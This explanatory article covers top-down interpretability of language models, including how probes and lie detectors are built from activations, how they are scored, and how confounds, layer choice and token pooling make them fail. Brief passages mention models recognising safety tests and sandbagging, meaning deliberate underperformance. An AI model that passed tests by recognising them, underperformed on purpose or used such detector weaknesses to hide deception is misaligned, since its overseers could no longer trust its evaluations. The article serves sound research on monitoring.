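# Top-down interpretability: reading what language models represent, and how well it has worked

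## What does it mean to read a model from the top down?

Top-down interpretability is a family of methods for studying neural networks, especially large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher starts with a concept that people already care about, such as honesty or suspicion of being tested, and looks for signs of it in the numbers a model computes as it processes text, without first working out what the model's individual parts do. Zou, Phan and colleagues argued for working in this order in *Representation Engineering* (2023), although several of the techniques are older.

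Researchers look inside models mostly because they can't learn enough from behaviour alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that two models can give identical answers but compute them in quite different ways. A model can also pass a safety test because it has learned to recognise tests.

### From tokens to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is thousands long in a large model, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two modules. The attention module brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can reflect a river mentioned earlier in the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes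 each token's vector separately, and researchers credit it with much of the model's ability to recall facts.

Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds that update to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the same vector after attention has added to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the resulting scores become probabilities for the next token.

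An activation, or hidden state, is the list of numbers this process produces at one layer for one token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 50 layers produces 50,000 activations in the residual stream alone. Anyone who has the model on their own computer can print these lists, but they will learn nothing from reading the raw numbers.

One reason is that the individual positions in the list have no special status. If you rotated the residual stream's whole space and adjusted the model's weights to match, the model would write exactly the same text, but the numbers in its activations would be different. So it makes little sense to ask what the seventh number stands for. Inside an MLP the positions do matter, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so researchers can sensibly talk about single neurons there. But single neurons are hard to interpret. *Mechanistic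 Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and letting the concepts overlap. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for this because the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had more neurons than it needed.

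### Directions

A direction often carries meaning. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one axis for each of its numbers. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, an arrow from the origin, and an activation may lie far along it, a little way along it, or on the opposite side.

A primer published on the blog Astral Codex Ten uses a toy network of three neurons. Averaging its activations over many texts about cats gives the vector (0.8, 0, 0.35), which is a candidate for the "cat direction". Finding a good direction in a real model takes more care than one average. We can compare a new activation with the cat direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the products. If a sentence about a vet produces the activation (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), the dot product is 0.72 + 0 + 0.105 = 0.825. If a sentence about tax produces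 (0.1, 0.9, 0), it is 0.08, so the vet sentence is far more cat-like by this measure.

An activation with only three numbers has little room for anything else, but one with thousands can score high on many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input about the Matterhorn, which yields an activation far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself.

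The linear representation hypothesis is that models store concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues define a linear concept as one with a direction whose dot product with the model's activations roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and which shifts the model's behaviour to match when added or subtracted. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, note that if concepts were tangled together nonlinearly, changing one might alter others unpredictably, and most top-down tools would stop working.

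The early evidence came from word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between a language model's vectors for "man" and "woman" was about the same as the difference between its vectors for "king" and "queen", so subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". This became the field's most famous example, but the pattern generalised less well than that fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly got 75% of such analogies right on the original kind of test but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

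They also retell a case from 2023 that shows how much depends on choosing the right concept. Researchers trained linear probes on the activations of a small model that had learned from records of the board game Othello. (A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations while the model stays fixed.) Probes for whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model's activations did encode the board state along directions, but according to whose turn it was rather than by color alone.

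The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept a model uses has its own direction, and a weak version, in which some do. The strong version looks wrong. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes models that lay out the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot capture, and use it for sums such as "two days from Monday". The geometry is still disputed; a later paper on the same weekdays is titled *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" and the weak one well supported. A concept with curved structure can still have a useful direction. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that a model compares numbers using a linear representation even though the numbers also lie on a curve.

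The problem with the weak version is that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a specific model, layer, concept and dataset, and that evidence for one combination does not apply to others. They add that the best-known mathematical arguments for linear concepts apply only to the last layer, just before the model scores the next token. Much top-down work studies the middle layers, where the support for linearity is empirical.

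### Two ways in

Bottom-up interpretability takes the network apart, describes the parts, and builds an explanation out of them. The parts may be neurons, circuits (small sub-networks of components that together carry out one task), or the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. Many researchers call this work "mechanistic interpretability", but usage varies, and Barez and colleagues also count concept-based work as mechanistic if it includes interventions.

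A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations. It turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $h$ by adding up the few dictionary vectors whose entries are not zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $D$ is the learned dictionary. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises large entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find. Researchers name the features afterwards, for instance by looking at the texts that switch each one on. The best-known example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic, that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the model's text drifted towards the bridge.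 How useful such dictionaries have been is a matter of dispute.

The two approaches differ in the order of work rather than in geometry, since an SAE feature is also a direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes bottom-up work as starting with components and looking for their roles, while concept-based work starts with roles and looks for the components that fill them.

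Zou and colleagues explained the contrast using two views of the brain from the neuroscientists Barack and Krakauer. In the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from connections between cells, so explaining a thought means tracing a circuit. In the Hopfieldian view, cognition consists of patterns of activity across populations of cells, which scientists can study without knowing how the cells are connected. Bottom-up interpretability resembles the Sherringtonian approach, and Zou and colleagues wanted a Hopfieldian approach to language models.

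Their argument is partly about levels of explanation. Someone could in principle understand a program from its assembly code, but this is rarely the useful way to do it. They also cite experiments in which a network still worked surprisingly well after researchers removed whole layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fixed circuits explain everything.

The argument against top-down search is that it can find only what somebody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only after taking the network apart, and nobody would have thought to test for it beforehand. The trade-off seems to be that a developer with a specific worry, such as whether a model is lying, can look for it directly without a complete account of the network,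 but will miss dangers she hasn't thought of.

### Present, used, causal

Suppose a probe detects deception in a model's activations. This might mean that the activations contain information an outsider can extract with the right tool, that the model normally uses this information to produce its answers, or that an experimenter can change the model's behaviour by changing the activations. People regularly conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

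Presence is the easiest to establish. *Before the Choice* (2026) observes that in a deterministic model the full input constrains every later activation, so a probe cannot extract anything that the prompt did not already contain. If the deceptive prompts in a probe's training data happen to mention money, a probe meant to detect deception may detect mentions of money instead. Even a sound probe may detect information that the model does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one setting, on trials where the model gave the wrong answer, a probe on the final layer could still recover the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the chance rate.

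Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and measuring how the model's output changes, which is called ablation. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this for a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The model was shown factual statements and told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The team used an SAE to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. Shared features still had the larger effect in a held-out check, but the gap was much narrower,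 12% against 8.5%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Much of what the probe detected had little to do with the model's answer.

Removal can mislead too. Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so an unchanged answer does not prove that the part was idle.

Successful interventions are also limited evidence of how a model represents something. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports experiments that swap activations between inputs in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activations for the objects changed the model's count, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could easily read the count, but swapping activations did not change it. Barez and colleagues make a related point about language models. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from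 refusing requests, but this does not show that the direction is the only way, or even the main way, the model represents refusal.

Zou and colleagues sort the possible experiments into four kinds, which match these claims fairly well. Correlation experiments test whether the direction predicts the concept, which gives evidence about presence. Manipulation experiments test whether boosting or suppressing the direction changes behaviour, which gives evidence about control. Termination experiments test whether performance drops without the direction, and recovery experiments test whether performance returns when the direction is put back after a complete removal. These last two come closest to testing use. Zou and colleagues rely mainly on correlation and manipulation in their paper.

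### Scoring a detector

Claims about presence usually come with a number, most often the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Say a lie detector gives four lies the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. That makes 20 possible pairs of one lie and one honest answer. The lie has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

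To use the detector, someone has to pick a threshold above which it raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four lies and flags one of the five honest answers. The share of harmless cases that a detector flags is its false positive rate, here 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every lie but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms but misses half the lies. The AUROC stays at 0.85 whichever threshold is chosen, because it measures only how well the detector ranks lies above honest answers.

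In deployment, the false positive rate often matters more, since lies may be rare. If a detector with a 1% false positive rate screens a million honest conversations and 100 dishonest ones, and catches all 100, it raises 10,100 alarms, of which 10,000 are false.

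## How do you find a concept in a model's activations?

To find a direction for honesty, a researcher runs a model on texts that differ in honesty, saves the activations, and computes a vector from them. She can then score any new activation by taking its dot product with that vector, as in the cat example. Much of the literature computes the vector with one of four methods, which differ mainly in how many labels they need and how they use those labels.

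### Difference in means

The simplest recipe averages the activations in each group and subtracts one average from the other. If $\mu_+$ is the mean activation over the honest texts and $\mu_-$ the mean over the dishonest ones, the direction is

$$d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

and a new activation $h$ gets the score $d \cdot h$. To turn the score into a verdict we need a threshold. The natural choice is the score of the point halfway between the two means.

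In a model with only three numbers per activation, the honest mean might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) and the dishonest mean (0.1, 0.2, 0.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives $d$ = (0.8, −0.1, 0.1). The halfway point between the means is (0.5, 0.15, 0.55), and its score is 0.4 − 0.015 + 0.055 = 0.44. If a new text produces the activation (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), the score is 0.56 − 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.58. This is above 0.44, so we read the text as honest.

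The method is appealing partly because it has almost nothing to tune. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) report that early work often subtracted the activations of a single pair of texts, and that averaging over larger sets gave better directions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark used the same vector as a classifier, which they called mass-mean probing, and concluded that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes.

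But the subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups, including those unrelated to honesty. Suppose every honest example was also polite and every dishonest one was rude. The two means and the direction would be the same as before, but politeness might account for (0.8, 0, 0) of the difference and honesty only for the remaining (0, −0.1, 0.1). A polite lie would then produce an activation near (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), which scores 0.75, and we would read it as honest. A rude truth would produce one near (0.1, 0.1, 0.6), which scores 0.13, and we would read it as a lie.

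Testing on held-out examples would not expose the mistake. The honest texts are also the polite ones in those examples, so a politeness detector would sort them correctly.

### Logistic regression

A logistic-regression probe turns the score into a probability:

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

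$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p(h_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an honest text and 0 for a dishonest one. Confident mistakes cost the most. Giving a lie a 60% probability of being honest adds about 0.9 to the sum, and giving it 99% adds about 4.6. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples can nearly always find some direction that separates the examples by luck.

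The weight vector $w$ is the direction, and it can differ a lot from the difference in means because logistic regression takes into account how much each number varies within a group. In the worked example, the difference in means is 0.8 in the first position and −0.1 in the second. Suppose that within each group the first position has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.01. For bell-shaped, uncorrelated data, the best weight for each position is the difference divided by the variance, so the first gets 0.8 and the second gets −10, and the probe would rely mostly on the second position.

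This tends to make logistic regression a better classifier, but not necessarily a better guide to what the model uses. Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction for "utility", roughly how pleasant a situation is, in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from Meta. Logistic regression had the highest accuracy, but strengthening or suppressing its direction changed the model's text little or not at all. Difference in means did best across the classification, manipulation and removal tests combined.

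*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) classifies probes by a similar distinction. It calls mass-mean probes "geometry-oriented", along with support vector machines, which find the flat boundary with the widest margin on either side. It calls logistic regression and small neural networks "statistics-based" because they are trained only to predict the labels.

### Linear Artificial Tomography

Zou and colleagues modelled their own recipe on brain imaging and named it Linear Artificial Tomography, or LAT. It has three steps.

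The first step is to design the stimulus and the task. For a concept such as truthfulness, the prompt asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", so that the model is about to make the judgement. For a process such as lying, the same statement appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The wording matters, because accuracy on the utility task fell sharply without the template.

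The second step is to collect activations. For a concept, Zou and colleagues by default take the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. For honesty, they cut the response off after each token and save the activation at every cut, because the model's honesty or dishonesty continues throughout the response.

The third step finds the direction. For each pair $i$, take the honest activation minus the dishonest one, flip the sign of every other difference, and rescale:

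$$\delta_i = \text{normalise}\big((-1)^i\,(h_i^+ - h_i^-)\big)$$

The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most. This direction, the first principal component, is $v$, and the score of a new activation $h$ is $v \cdot h$.

The sign flip is needed because PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean of the data. If every difference ran from dishonest to honest, as (0.8, −0.1, 0.1) does, subtracting the mean would remove what the pairs have in common. After the flip, half the differences lie near (0.8, −0.1, 0.1) and half near (−0.8, 0.1, −0.1), so their mean is about zero and they spread out along the line we want.

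LAT uses some labels, although Zou and colleagues describe it as unsupervised because PCA does not use any. PCA finds a line but does not determine which end represents honesty, so they use labels to choose the sign, and often a small labelled set to choose the layer. For honesty, they also know which instruction each text followed.

Zou and colleagues typically needed only 5 to 128 examples. The honesty direction separated held-out statements made under the two instructions with more than 90% accuracy. Results were less stable on question-answering benchmarks, where a small fraction of runs did much worse than the average. They attributed this to samples that happened to share some superficial difference, which the first component picked up. In their survey, Wehner and colleagues report the more general criticism that the direction of greatest variance need not be the one that separates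 the groups.

### Contrast-consistent search

People can't reliably label statements as true or false when they don't know the answers, as may happen if models come to represent facts that people can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and looks for a direction in the model's activations that fits this pattern.

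It starts from a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". The model processes both. The most obvious difference between the two activations is the final word, so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. It then trains a probe $p$, of the same form as in logistic regression, to minimise the average over all questions of

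$$\underbrace{\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to answer 0.5 to everything. The confidence term prevents this by penalising pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final answer averages the two estimates of "Yes", here (0.9 + (1 − 0.2))/2 = 0.85.

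Like LAT, CCS doesn't determine the sign, because swapping true and false throughout leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose the sign that gave the higher test accuracy, though they also sketched a way to choose it without labels. Later work still uses labels to choose it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) chooses the sign that gives the higher AUROC, and reads the layer where CCS did best on an unmodified set of maths problems.

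Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks from film reviews to common sense. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information in the activations.

When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one, the accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They mention in a footnote that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the model copying errors while still representing the right answers. They did not test CCS on models that were actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

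### Choices that decide the result

Two teams can follow the same method and find different directions, because the method doesn't specify which texts to use or where in the model to look.

The choice of texts probably matters most. A contrast pair consists of two texts that match except for the concept, so whatever they share cancels out in the subtraction. If the honest and dishonest texts are unrelated, their other differences remain. Even pairs can differ in unintended ways. In one common format, the model sees a question with two answers marked A and B, followed by the letter of one of them. If the honest answer is always A, the direction may measure the letter instead of honesty, so Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order of the answers. They also warn that examples written by a language model, though cheap, may contain the model's own biases and errors. A small set can be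 enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its directions from 16 pairs of prompts, and used random directions as a baseline to show how much of a result could come from chance.

Most researchers compute a direction at every layer and then pick one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) picks the earliest layer that reaches the highest AUROC on a held-out part of its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finer-grained method from 2023, inference-time intervention, which fits a separate probe to each attention head (one of the units that work in parallel inside an attention module) and keeps the heads whose probes do best on validation data.

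Choosing the layer by its test score makes a method look better than it is. Zou and colleagues tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one set of examples and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, LAT scored 54.2% at the layer chosen on validation data and 64.2% at the layer with the best test score.

Results can also depend on which part of the model the activations come from. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which reads the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. On the misleading prompts, CCS kept its accuracy with encoder activations, but with decoder activations its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that activations further from the output are less closely related to the answer the model is about to give.

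The choice of token matters for similar reasons. Researchers usually read the last token because attention can by then have brought in information from the whole text. But its activations also reflect whatever else is shaping the model's answer. Zou and colleagues tested this by adding a hint to the prompt, in which the user suggests a random answer but asks what the model thinks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the hint lowered utility accuracy from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token "happiness", which comes earlier in the prompt.

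The advantage wasn't universal. In the largest model, on a set of science questions, the hint did less damage to readings from the first two pieces of the word "truthfulness" than to readings from the last token, but it did more damage to readings from the third piece, "ness".

A response gets a score for each token, and these scores have to be combined, or pooled, into one. Averaging can hide a short lie. If 99 tokens score 0.1 for dishonesty and one scores 0.9, the average is 0.108. Taking the maximum gives 0.9, but it also lets a single odd token cause a false positive. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions estimated at the last token to all the tokens of a text. Taking the maximum gave a lower AUROC than using the last token alone for every concept and model tested. That may be because a direction fitted at the last token doesn't suit the others,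 so the result doesn't rule out pooling with directions fitted to all the tokens, which the paper did not test.

Zou and colleagues built a lie detector that scores each token rather than giving a single verdict. It adds up the dishonesty scores from the middle 20 layers and displays the total for each token across the text. The totals were high where the model lied, but also where it was only considering what would happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues suggest that the phrase itself may be strongly associated with immorality, in which case the detector does not reliably track intent.

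### Has the probe done the work itself?

A probe is a trained model, and a flexible enough probe can learn a task that the network it reads has never learned. An activation usually contains enough information to identify its word, so the probe could memorise which words go with which labels. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence of how the network represents the concept.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to label each word as a noun, verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a preposition. Since these labels have nothing to do with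 grammar, a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the large neural network learned the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about what ELMo represents. Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may have come from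 making individual words easier to identify.

The usual response is to keep probes simple, which in current work often lowers performance only slightly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer to a medical question was correct. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC by an average of only 0.037 on facts not used in training. But a linear probe can still learn random labels, and Hewitt and Liang's got 71.2% of them right.

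A second response is to report results on control data alongside the real results. In an unusually clean example, the probes in *Refit the Probe* (2026) scored at least 99.97% on parity, the task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%.

Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) prompts the language model itself for the labels instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on the real task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. Other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Activations that make words easy to tell apart can also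 contribute. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes another measure, the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations. A probe scores worse on this measure if it has to be complex or needs a lot of data to reach its accuracy.

None of this solves the problem of the polite liar. A probe can be highly selective because it detects something else that always accompanies the target property, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity shows that the representation genuinely encodes that property. In the worked example, a politeness detector would do very well on the real labels and fail on shuffled ones, so it would count as highly selective. The medical study has the same limit. With shuffled labels, its probes fell from an AUROC of 0.71–0.77 to an average of 0.488, and the study concludes that they were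 detecting correctness and not spurious structure. Shuffling does rule out memorisation, but it can't rule out some other property that correct answers tend to share, because it breaks the link between the labels and that property too.

A better control holds the suspected confound fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. The researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. A probe that relied on position alone would do as well on these labels as on the real ones. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model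 and 0.263 in the other.

### The dispute over unsupervised truth-finding

The case for CCS depends on the claim that few features of a language model behave like truth under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) disputed this claim with a proof and experiments in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

The proof works for any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether they contain the letter z. A probe can give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 if the question contains a z and 0 if it doesn't, and give the "No" text the opposite. The two probabilities always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero, even though the probe answers "No" to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has no z. A second theorem shows that for any CCS probe and any way of answering the questions, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those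 answers.

So the loss doesn't single out truth. But as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, training may not find a silly probe, and a linear probe may not be able to express one. What CCS finds in practice depends on which features stand out most in the activations, and this has to be tested by experiment.

In the first test, researchers added a random word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt containing a film review. CCS should have found whether the review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted which word had been added, with 100% accuracy.

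Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so the second test replaced them with an opinion. Each prompt said that a character named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. In an instruction-tuned model, the effect was equally clear only when Alice stated her view emphatically and repeatedly.

In the third test, the prompts contained examples in which Alice sorted texts by topic and always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. This test is the closest to a realistic failure, because the prompts did not include an opinion about the text in question. When the researchers asked about new texts, nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and the right answer for everything else. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting values. PCA and another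 clustering method were less affected.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA makes no use of consistency. In the original results, a PCA version had already reached 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. CCS's performance seems to come mostly from the contrast pairs and only slightly from the consistency requirement.

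One defense of the approach, which Burns made in 2022, is that a model may have only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few. Representing what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

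The other reply is to remove the distracting feature before searching. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) first groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the prompts ending in "Banana" form one cluster and those ending in "Shed" form another, normalising removes the difference between the two clusters. This helps when the distracting feature splits the data into clear groups, but it doesn't show whose beliefs the remaining direction represents.

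I think the objection largely succeeds against CCS as a way of finding truth without any outside check. It is a weaker argument against probing in general, because logistic regression with true labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But someone has to supply those labels, which is the problem CCS was meant to solve, and what people believe to be true isn't always what the model represents as true.

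### Separating a concept from its companions

The most direct remedy for a confound is to vary it independently of the concept. In the worked example, this means adding polite lies and rude truths to the training data, in equal numbers. The honest mean becomes (0.5, 0.1, 0.6) and the dishonest mean (0.5, 0.2, 0.5), so the direction is now (0, −0.1, 0.1), with no politeness component. The polite lie at (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.03, below the new midpoint of 0.04, and the rude truth scores 0.05. The probe now classifies both correctly, though by a much smaller margin, since most of the old difference was politeness.

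In many training sets for lie detectors, the model tells the truth when it complies with its instructions, so a probe can mistake compliance for truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* addressed this confound by adding training examples in which instructions and truth conflict. The resulting probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, by far the best result, on a test set where truthful answers tended to be the non-compliant ones. It also scored perfectly on three datasets built around such confounds, which the researchers call unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate exactly those concepts.

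The remedy works only for confounds that somebody has thought of, and some are easy to overlook. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* notes that early truth probes failed on simple negations. A probe trained only on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" may have learned which words tend to occur together, and "Paris is not the capital of France" contains the same words. The paper therefore gives more weight to results on data unlike the training set than to results on held-out data that resembles it.

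A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It did little better than chance, although a probe trained on sandbagging did well using just 100 principal components of the role-play activations. When they restricted the role-play probe to about 14 well-chosen components from that set, it came close to the sandbagging probe. So a usable direction existed, but ordinary training on role-play didn't find it. However, they needed labelled sandbagging examples to choose the components, and someone facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have such examples. Letting a language model choose components from descriptions of what they seemed to encode recovered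 only a quarter of the improvement.

Researchers can also test a direction causally, by adding it to the activations or removing it. If adding the supposed honesty direction makes the model more courteous but no more truthful, the direction measures politeness. Zou and colleagues report that the model answered honestly when they added their honesty direction and lied when they subtracted it, which a politeness direction would not explain. The effect of removing a direction is harder to interpret, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the activation. The title *Refit the Probe* suggests training a fresh probe after the removal to see whether it can still find the concept.

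## Does changing a representation remove the behaviour?

A researcher who has found a direction for honesty can use it to score activations, and also to change them while the model runs and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The two basic operations are steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, and ablation, which removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction.

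### Adding a direction and taking it away

For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, steering computes

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Ablation computes

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The activation $h$ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has a score $h \cdot v$ of 0.52 along the direction $v$ = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Steering with $\alpha = 2$ adds $2v$ to give (2.1, 0.3, 1.4), which scores 2.52. Ablation subtracts $0.52v$ to give (0.084, 0.3, −0.112), which scores 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount. With $\alpha = -1$, a score of 0.52 becomes −0.48 and a score of 1.5 becomes 0.5, while ablation sets both to 0. The vector can come from any of the methods in the previous section, or from a written description of an activation, edited by a researcher.

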